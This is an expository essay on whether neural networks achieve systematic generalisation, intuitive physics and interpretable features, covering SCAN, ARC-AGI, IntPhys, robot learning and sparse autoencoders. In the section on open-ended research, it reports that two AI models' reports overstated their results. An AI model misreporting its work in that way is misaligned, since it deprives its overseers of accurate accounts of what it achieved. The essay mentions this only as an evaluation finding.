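Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument makes no exception for networks that run a symbol system. If it worked, it would show that those networks can't represent structured thoughts either, but everyone agrees that they can.

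Chalmers traced the mistake to the assumption that each idea has fixed units of its own. In many networks, an idea is a pattern across units that also help represent other ideas, and the pattern can change with the idea's role. For example, "John" can affect the pattern differently depending on whether he loves or is loved.

He tested this with sentences such as "John loves Michael". One network learned to compress each sentence into the activity of 13 units. A second network learned from 75 examples to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive version, "Michael is loved by John". It then converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly. The experiment was tiny, and the first network had already trained on all the sentences, including the 50 test ones. But it showed that a network can respond to a sentence's structure without first extracting the separate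 words, as a symbol system would.

In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised a different objection. They conceded that a network could be wired to be systematic, but pointed out that it could equally be wired not to be, so networks don't explain why people always are. Chalmers answered that a brain wired slightly differently might not be systematic either. Symbol systems can also fail to be systematic, since a programmer could write a rule that allows "John" only as a subject. No design guarantees systematicity by itself, so it matters more whether a system's development reliably produces it.

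Associationism is the old theory that minds learn by gradually adjusting the links between things they experience. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionist learning was too much like associationism, because it depends on how often things occur together. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that deep learning has largely refuted the claim that such learning is too weak, since the same gradual correction of errors now trains networks for language, images and games.

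His conclusion is more modest than his title. He thinks the learning process is associationist but the trained system often isn't, because a language model working through a problem looks more like someone reasoning than like one of Pavlov's dogs. He also credits designs such as attention, which no early associationist imagined, and leaves open how systematic the networks are. Fodor and Pylyshyn may therefore have been right that thought needs structured representations but wrong to doubt that gradual learning could produce them.

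### The network that couldn't jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, used a small artificial language called SCAN to test whether training produces systematicity. SCAN has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct sequence is two left turns, a jump and three steps. They tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time.

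When the researchers trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. Even with only 4% of the commands used for training, accuracy was about 93%, so the networks could handle commands they had not memorised.

Lake and Baroni then showed the networks "jump" only by itself, along with every command for the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". When the networks had to carry out commands like "jump twice", the best one got 1.2% right. When "turn left" was the command they had seen only by itself, the best network got 90.3% right.

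The difference probably arose because the left turn appeared in many other training commands, such as "walk left", so the networks could learn how it combined with other actions, while the jump was never combined with anything. The network's internal activity for "run" was close to that for "look" and "walk", but its activity for "jump" was not close to that for any other command. Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the others to only 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter command "jump right and turn left".

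A network with random starting weights has no prior information that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", a point Lake and Baroni partly concede, whereas an adult who meets a new verb has already met thousands of others. The result is good evidence that standard networks of 2017 didn't find general rules in the data, but it isn't a fair comparison with an experienced speaker, and the study didn't test any people.

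### Practice with invented words

The same researchers tested people six years later. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught 25 adults an invented language whose meanings were coloured circles. Some words stood for a colour, and others said what to do with the words around them:

- "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue.
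- "fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" places its neighbours in alternation, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" puts what follows it before what precedes it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

The participants had to work out these rules from 14 examples and apply them to new phrases such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green. They were right 80.7% of the time. Their mistakes followed patterns, such as giving one circle for every word.

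The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable weights and no built-in rules for handling symbols. It trained on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each language, it received some examples and had to answer new questions, so it got better at learning such languages. The researchers then froze its weights and gave it the test they had given people. The best network from ten training runs was right 82.4% of the time when it chose among its answers according to their probabilities, and 100% of the time when it always gave the most probable one.

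This is strong evidence that an ordinary network can be systematic, but weaker evidence that networks and people become systematic in the same way. The researchers included human-like errors in the training answers, at about the rate people made them, so similar errors in the test are to be expected. They also say that nobody grows up practising on thousands of random grammars, although they think children may become more systematic with practice.

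The same method cut the error rate on the "jump" problem to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for a transformer of the same design with ordinary training. But on standard tests that required longer outputs or new sentence structures, the error rate was 100%. Millière and Buckner report that critics found other failures, such as when a task required more repetitions than the network had seen in training. A symbolic rule for repetition works for any number, but people lose count, so whether the network failed depends partly on whether it was supposed to match an ideal reasoner or a human one.

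### What changes in large models

The "jump" test is hard to run on a large language model, because the model may have seen almost any construction a researcher could choose. Many studies therefore train transformers on artificial data in which the researchers know exactly what is new. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at recombining known words in familiar structures, although one with ordinary training failed the "jump" test. Standard transformers fail almost completely on structures that never appeared in training, such as more deeply nested phrases. Researchers later traced part of the failure on new structures to quirks in how the answers in one test were written, and the transformers improved considerably once those quirks were removed.

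Models also do much better when they can write out intermediate steps. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes models that learned operations such as reversing, rotating and removing duplicates. As with "jump", one operation appeared in training only by itself, while the others also appeared in sequences. If the models wrote out each step, they could still use that operation with high accuracy in sequences of up to nine steps. Without the written steps, accuracy was poor whichever operation had been trained only by itself. Writing out the steps turns an unfamiliar combination into a series of familiar operations, much as column addition does for a child.

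Models can also pick up new combinations from their input through in-context learning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that a network learning in context could reproduce human patterns of compositional generalisation, even when ordinary changes to its weights failed to produce them. Large language models could do so too, without training on miniature languages. One suggestion is that ordinary text provides similar practice, because writers constantly introduce names and terms and then use them in new sentences.

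According to the survey of earlier work in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), increasing model size and the amount of data can enable models to generalise to new combinations if the training examples are varied enough, but variety alone is not always sufficient.

### Puzzles that don't state their rules

In SCAN, the test-taker combines parts whose meanings it can learn in advance. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, require the test-taker to work out a new rule from a few examples. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, one before a change and one after it.

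Suppose the first pair shows a grey outline of a square on a black grid, then the same grid with the inside of the square coloured yellow. The second pair shows outlines of two other shapes, then the same outlines filled with yellow. The test grid contains an L-shaped outline. Most people would see that the rule is to fill closed shapes with yellow, and would colour the inside of the L.

Language models did poorly on these puzzles for years. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 5%. In December of that year, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which wrote long chains of reasoning, reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing. Chollet and colleagues then released a harder set, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), on which o3 scored 3%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on that set by November 2026, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra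 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Much smaller systems improved as well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition, whose winning programs can all run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a test of adapting to new interactive environments. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, find out what its actions do and guess the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%.

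That gap lasted about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from September, which differ by the software that connected the model to the game. Mowshowitz's article has the November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) has the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
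|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

### How much of the score belongs to the setup?

The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's adapted setup.

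Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues from the difference that the surrounding software, or harness, deserves the credit. But the adapted setup supplies memory, not the rules of any game, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too. The model also matters when the setup stays the same. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score could triple, it started at 33% at most, and GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% on the standard setup five weeks later.

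The lower score still shows a weakness. A model in the standard setup can write down anything, so it could in principle record everything it needs for the next move. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored more than a third lower when it had to rely on its own notes. People keep track of a short game without anyone setting up their memory for them.

With either setup, a correct solution doesn't prove that a model found the rule a person would. In the outline puzzle, a program could colour every black cell that has grey somewhere above, below, left and right of it. For the L, this gives the same answer as filling closed shapes. But if a square outline has nine cells inside and a gap in the middle of its right side, a person who fills only closed shapes leaves the inside black, while the program colours six of the nine cells.

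*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models grasp the rules behind a set of simpler puzzles by asking them to state those rules. On text versions of the puzzles, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface patterns more often than people's did. On image versions, accuracy dropped sharply, although the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone would have overestimated the models' grasp of the rules on text puzzles and underestimated it on image puzzles.

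Those models are now old, and the 2026 results look somewhat different. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the games in logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. An efficient player probably has a good model of how a game works, but ARC Prize did not compare Astra's rules with human players' rules.

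This behaviour also bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument, which contrasted networks with a computer that can be given more memory without any change to its design. They said that adding memory to a network meant adding units and so rewiring it. A language model that writes notes gains memory without rewiring, up to the length of input it can accept. It also writes in symbols, which it can combine by rules. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing the inside of the mind, and the symbols a model writes don't show whether it also uses symbols internally.

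### Proofs that nobody had found

Solving an open mathematical problem is better evidence that a model can combine ideas in new ways than solving a puzzle whose designer knows the answer, because an open problem has no known answer to memorise. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the low ARC-AGI-3 scores, proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that every network of points and lines in which no single line is the only connection between two parts has a collection of closed loops that uses every line exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, since each edge borders two faces.

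OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

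These results show that networks can do more than repeat what they have read, but not that they can do without human ideas. The Yang–Mills committee said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes AI-assisted searches that broke records for a type of equation by using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Human mathematicians also build on earlier techniques, so this dependence doesn't by itself distinguish networks from human mathematicians.

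### Research without an answer key

AI has done much worse when nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked two models to invent a neural network training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

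Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is the way models learn. A program can check thousands of attempted proofs and reward the ones that work, which gives training a reliable signal. But a research idea may take months to test, and experts may disagree about whether it was worth testing.

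The evidence for the gap is thin, though. Kirgis and colleagues used two questions, and Epoch AI's main result concerns one method. That comparison also favours people, because it used a human method that had succeeded, while many other human attempts presumably failed. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task without fully solving it, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent.

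*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, gives better evidence that the gap may close. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers. The gap could still be growing if models are improving faster on the checkable tasks.

Models may be slower to improve at judging which ideas deserve the effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, which scored close to chance or below it.

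## Predicting and handling the physical world

Nearly every baby expects a solid object to keep existing when hidden and to block whatever runs into it. Psychologists call this everyday knowledge of how objects behave intuitive physics, and machines that prove theorems still have less of it than people do.

### Looking longer at the impossible

Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look at events. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. The researchers then put a box in the screen's path, where the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box were gone. The babies looked longer at the impossible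 event, even though they were already used to seeing the screen swing that far.

A full swing also contains more movement than a partial one, and that alone might hold a baby's attention. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer reported in 1999 that babies preferred the full swing even with no box. In the original study, though, babies who saw the box outside the screen's path showed no such preference. Psychologists have since run many versions of the test with other objects and events. Other primates, crows and chicks seem to have some of the same expectations.

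### Prediction error as surprise

For a network that predicts video, researchers can measure prediction error instead of timing a gaze. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) did this with V-JEPA, a network from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA trains on ordinary videos with parts hidden. It predicts its own representation of each missing part rather than the pixels, so it can ignore details such as the exact flicker of leaves. In the test, V-JEPA predicts the next stretch of a clip, and the researchers use the distance between the predicted and actual representations as a measure of surprise.

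For a matched pair of clips, the score is

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average prediction error. A positive score counts as a correct answer.

Suppose a ball rolls towards a brick. In the possible clip it bounces off, and in the impossible clip it passes straight through. If the model's prediction errors are 0.41 for the bounce and 0.46 for the straight path, the score is +0.05 and the model is right. But it might just be worse at predicting straight paths, so the designers add a second pair without the brick, in which the straight path is possible and the bounce is not. If the errors are now 0.45 for the straight path and 0.42 for the bounce, the score is −0.03. The model gets one pair right and one wrong, which is no better than guessing.

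V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and in 66% and 62% of the pairs in two other sets. A version trained on one week of video still beat chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects.

The 98% is no longer good evidence for that. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of IntPhys produced impossible clips by joining two computer-generated videos, and that the faint graininess of the picture changes at the join. A simple program that looks for this change, with no information about objects, picks the impossible clip 99.8% of the time. After the researchers removed the flaw, the score of V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, dropped from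 87.3% to 69.4%, and the best model they tested scored 70.8%. These scores are still well above chance, so they partly support the original conclusion.

Averaging the error over a whole clip can also hide a network's response to an impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a V-JEPA network on video from cameras worn by infants and young children. In one pair of possible and impossible clips, the error at the location of the impossible event was 0.069 higher in the impossible clip, as it should be. But the average over the whole clip was 0.017 lower, so the usual scoring marked the network wrong. At an early stage of training, the two scoring methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs, and both marked the network right on fewer than half of the 150.

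The objection to the drawbridge experiment applies even more strongly to V-JEPA 2. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made clips of a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a hole. In both cases, the ball either stopped at that height or kept falling. On average, V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it, so the error depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether the movement was physically possible.

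The network's activity contains some of the missing information. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that activity, and it distinguished possible from impossible events in new scenes with about 58% accuracy. A more flexible classifier in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reached 78%, and shuffling the frames cut its accuracy by 24 percentage points, so it used the order of events. However, these classifiers learned from labelled examples of impossible events, which babies don't get.

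### How far the gap has narrowed

The best-known harder test is *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with 1,416 realistic clips in which objects disappear behind obstacles or because the camera moves. On the main set, the majority vote of three human viewers was correct 96.4% of the time. The best models of 2025 scored close to chance, with 57.5% for V-JEPA 2 and 55.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

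By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 77.4% and Google's Gemini-4 Argon 74.6%. Villar-Corrales and colleagues take these scores from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, which gives leading models the same set of tests, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The gap between people and the best model has therefore roughly halved, from about 39 points to about 19.

The progress did not come from the networks built to predict video. All of those that Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested on IntPhys 2 scored within the range expected from guessing, even though choosing between two clips is easier than judging clips one at a time, as the large multimodal models had to do.

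It is unclear how the multimodal models do this. Villar-Corrales and colleagues built a further test in which a model has to match sights with sounds, such as an object's material with the sound it makes. Gemini-4 Argon matched materials correctly in 79.0% of real recordings but only 58.5% of artificial pairs that differed only in material. The researchers suspect that the model recalls how familiar objects sound instead of working out the answer from the clip.

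Another part of their test is a version of the three-cups game. Each item first shows which unfamiliar sound goes with which movement of the cups. A series of sounds then describes the moves, and the player has to pick the picture with the ball in the right place. People got 84.4% right and no model beat chance, although the same models do far better in mathematics.

As in object recognition, similar accuracy doesn't imply similar methods. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, used 1,200 clips that stop before showing whether two objects will touch. Classifiers trained on V-JEPA 2's activity predicted the outcome correctly 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%, but their majority answers differed on 26.4% of clips, compared with 4.8% between two random halves of the human group. If the errors of people and the network were unrelated, their answers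 would differ on about 39% of clips, so they do share some difficulties. The network did better than people on linked objects and worse on rows of dominoes, which require following a chain of events past the end of the clip.

### Moravec's paradox and the laundry

Babies learn to reach for and grasp objects in their first year, long before they can add, while computers did arithmetic decades before any robot could tidy a room. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* traces this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, to a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve skill at seeing and moving, which now feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we are not very good at it.

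Handling a shirt, which people do without effort, involves keeping track of much more than handling a mug does. Six numbers give a mug's position and orientation, three for each. Describing a crumpled shirt by a grid of 400 points takes 1,200 numbers, many of the points are hidden in the folds, and every pull moves many of them at once. According to Knowable Magazine, one robotic method in a 2024 study scored only 0.41 at folding a rectangular cloth in half, on a scale where 1 means the two halves overlap perfectly.

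Data may matter as much as evolution. People have written down trillions of words, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while folding a shirt. Robot developers now collect such data themselves, and results have changed quickly.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

Most of the recent systems are vision-language-action models. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it turns a camera image and an instruction into movements.

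*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested one of these networks on a real robot arm, with ten attempts per task. On long tasks outside its training conditions, some involving only unfamiliar kinds of objects, the network scored 82.5%, versus 47.5% for a similar network without the extra pre-training. These scores give credit for each completed step. If a task had three steps and each succeeded independently 82.5% of the time, the robot would finish the whole task in 56% of attempts.

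*VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a test designed so that other laboratories can repeat it, found much less success. Under unfamiliar conditions, a robot completed 27% of attempts at eight tasks. It succeeded in 26 of 60 attempts at the four tasks that called for a single result, such as putting bread on a plate or folding a towel. In the four that required it to do something a set number of times, such as pressing a button, it succeeded in only 6 of 60. A robot that acts on the current image alone cannot tell the second press from the third, so it can lose count even if it is dexterous.

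Results in simulated homes are similarly mixed. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports 57.4% average success on a large set of household tasks after training on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, about 17 years of a person's waking life. In early 2026, the top entry in another simulation, which covers 1,000 everyday activities, finished 12.4% of its tasks, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. The headline is misleading because the figure comes from simulated robots, not physical ones.

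In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of challenges for home robots, including buttoning and hanging up a shirt. He expected home robots to be another 15 years away, but robots met his challenges within months (Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). A robot that can do a task once may still fail at it often. The company Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of 52% on its versions of the tasks. In July 2026, the company Sunday reported that its robot folded laundry with 99% success in homes where it had never been (humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”*).

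Robots can now fold clothes in an unfamiliar room, long a favourite example of what machines can't do. They still lack the range of an ordinary person, who can walk into the same room and also find the iron, mend the hem and notice that the bath is overflowing.

### Predicting the result of a movement

When a person folds a shirt, visual information takes roughly a tenth of a second to alter a movement already under way. A hand moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres in that time, so a brain that relied on sight alone would always be responding to a position the hand had already left.

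The brain gets round this by predicting. When it sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to estimate what the movement will do and how it will feel. Neuroscientists call the system that makes this estimate a forward model. People can't easily tickle themselves because the brain reduces its response to a touch it has predicted. In 1999, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert had people stroke their own palms through a robot. When the robot delayed the stroke by a fraction of a second, people found it more ticklish.

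Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi showed in 1994 that such predictions are learned. Their volunteers held a robotic handle that pushed the hand off course as they reached for a target. With practice they reached straight again. When the researchers switched the force off, the volunteers veered the opposite way because they were still compensating for it.

Much of this learning depends on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. People with damage to it can still move, but they overshoot, and they adapt poorly to changes like the robot's push. The cerebellum's main output cells, called Purkinje cells, each receive more than 100,000 weak inputs and one very strong one. David Marr and James Albus proposed around 1970 that the strong input fires after an error and changes whichever weak synapses were active just before. The cerebellum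 would then avoid most of the credit-assignment problem, because a single layer of adjustable connections with its own error signal can learn much as Rosenblatt's perceptron did. Later experiments confirmed that the strong input can weaken those synapses, though it also carries signals unrelated to errors.

The body corrects its movements at several speeds. A stretched muscle starts to resist within about a twentieth of a second through a loop in the spinal cord, and slower loops through the brain adjust the response to the person's goal. Robots also combine slow and fast control. A network may issue commands for a second of movement at once, while simple controllers in the joints correct the motors hundreds of times a second.

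Many vision-language-action models have no explicit forward model and learn mainly by imitating recorded actions. A network that predicts what the camera will show after a given action is a closer counterpart to the brain's forward model. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one whose prediction error rises when an object suddenly jumps to another place. Hristov and colleagues tested this network and two others by giving them the wrong action. The error rose in all three, as a forward model's should, but it also rose when the researchers changed only colours.

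A robot can plan with such a network by predicting the results of many possible movements and choosing the one that ends nearest the goal. Villar-Corrales and colleagues built a version that reached over 90% of goals two seconds away in simulated houses, but fewer than 2% of goals in other rooms. Planning a two-second walk took 14 seconds on one processor, whereas the brain updates its predictions while the hand is moving.

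### Does thinking need a body?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that cognition in general, not only skilled movement, depends on having a body. Brunton and Mineault debated the narrower question of whether a model of the brain should include a body.

Experience with action affects how kittens and human babies respond to what they see. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around, and its movements turned a carousel that carried the other, so the two saw much the same things. The kittens that walked developed normal responses to what they saw, but those that were carried did not blink at an approaching object or put out their paws when lowered towards a surface. They recovered after a couple of days of moving about freely. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham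 (2005) gave three-month-old babies sticky mittens that let them pick up toys. Babies who used the mittens before watching another person reach for a toy were more likely to notice what the person was reaching for than babies who watched first.

These experiments show that acting helps a developing brain make sense of what it sees. They don't show that adult reasoning requires a body. One well-known finding used to support that stronger claim was that people respond faster to a sentence about moving something away from them when their own hand also moves away, but the effect disappeared when many laboratories repeated the experiment together. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) also found that people born without arms could recognise and predict other people's hand movements as well as anyone else.

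Models trained mostly on text and images are a further difficulty for the strong claim. They have no limbs, yet they prove theorems and write software, and by 2026 they judged physical events in video far better than chance. Defenders can answer that the text was written by people with bodies, so the models have their experience of the world second-hand. That is true, but it concedes that experience can be passed on in words and pictures to something that never had it. (Whether words can mean anything to such a system is a separate question.)

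Learning from text and pictures has limits. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked vision-language models for numerical answers on more than 3,300 pairings of a video with a text, and found that they relied more on memorised facts than on the video and text they were given. Physical Intelligence trained a standard vision-language model on its household tasks but left out the company's broader robot training, and the model completed none of the tasks. Text and pictures seem to be enough for a good deal of reasoning about the physical world, but handling it has so far required data from physical bodies.

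Intuitive physics lies somewhere between the two. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that watching is not enough, and the poor results of networks trained on babies' head-camera video fit that view. Like the kittens that were carried in Held and Hein's carousel, those networks receive what a moving child saw without choosing any of the movements. But they also trained on far less video than the larger models, so their poor results could come from a lack of control, a lack of data, or both. Held and Hein's design would separate these explanations if one network chose a robot's movements and a second, identical network learned only from the recording.

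## What has been found inside language models

Held and Hein could judge what a kitten had learned only from how it behaved. Researchers can read every number a deep network computes, change some of them and see how the output changes. They can therefore look for the network's algorithm directly instead of inferring it from errors, though working out what the numbers mean is the hard part.

### More features than units

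Most units in a language model respond to many unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent far more features than it has units. On this explanation, which researchers call superposition, each feature is a direction in the activity of many units, and the directions overlap.

Two units can represent three features. Suppose feature A is the direction (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), like three evenly spaced spokes of a wheel. A feature's strength is read by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Setting negative readings to zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same step leaves only A and B. If all three are present,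 the activity is (0, 0) and the information is lost.

Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Beckmann and Queloz point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that text usually meets this condition. A passage about the Eiffel Tower, for example, is unlikely to involve quantum physics.

To find the directions, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic had released that March. The autoencoder approximates the activity x, taken from halfway through the model, as a sum of directions from a long list:

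x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

The longest list had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were. The approximation accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

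### Turning a feature up and down

One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. To test whether the model used the feature, the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it had none, but the altered model wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the altered model, which the company briefly opened to the public.

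Ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range, so this result shows that the feature can affect the output, but not how much it usually does. Another feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* passed a more varied set of tests. It responded to the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model predicted an error message for correct code. When they turned it down, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

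Some neurons in the human brain, like some features in language models, respond to the same thing in different forms. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from patients with epilepsy and found single neurons that responded to many different pictures of one person or landmark, and in some cases to the written name. Electrically stimulating the brain can also change what a patient perceives, somewhat as turning up a feature changes what a model writes.

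Later work has cast doubt on the labels. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly, because most of the text that activates the Golden Gate feature has nothing to do with the bridge, though it usually activates the feature only weakly. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that just under half of the autoencoder's features seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from a transformer that has learned nothing because its weights are random.

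The list of features also depends on the researchers' choices. A longer list may divide one feature into several narrower ones, and the method doesn't show which division is right. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there may be no single correct division, just as biologists can study the same animal as organs, cells or molecules. That seems reasonable, but it makes experiments that change a feature more important, because they test whether a proposed feature has any effect.

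### A network that learned clock arithmetic

Researchers also want to know the steps a network takes to compute with its features. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of a learned algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them.

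At first the network memorised the training sums. It soon got all of them right and most others wrong, and for thousands of passes through the training data it seemed to make no progress. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on sums outside the training data rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By then the network was adding by rotation. An ordinary clock shows how. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes an angle of 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. Two formulas from school trigonometry combine them:

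cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

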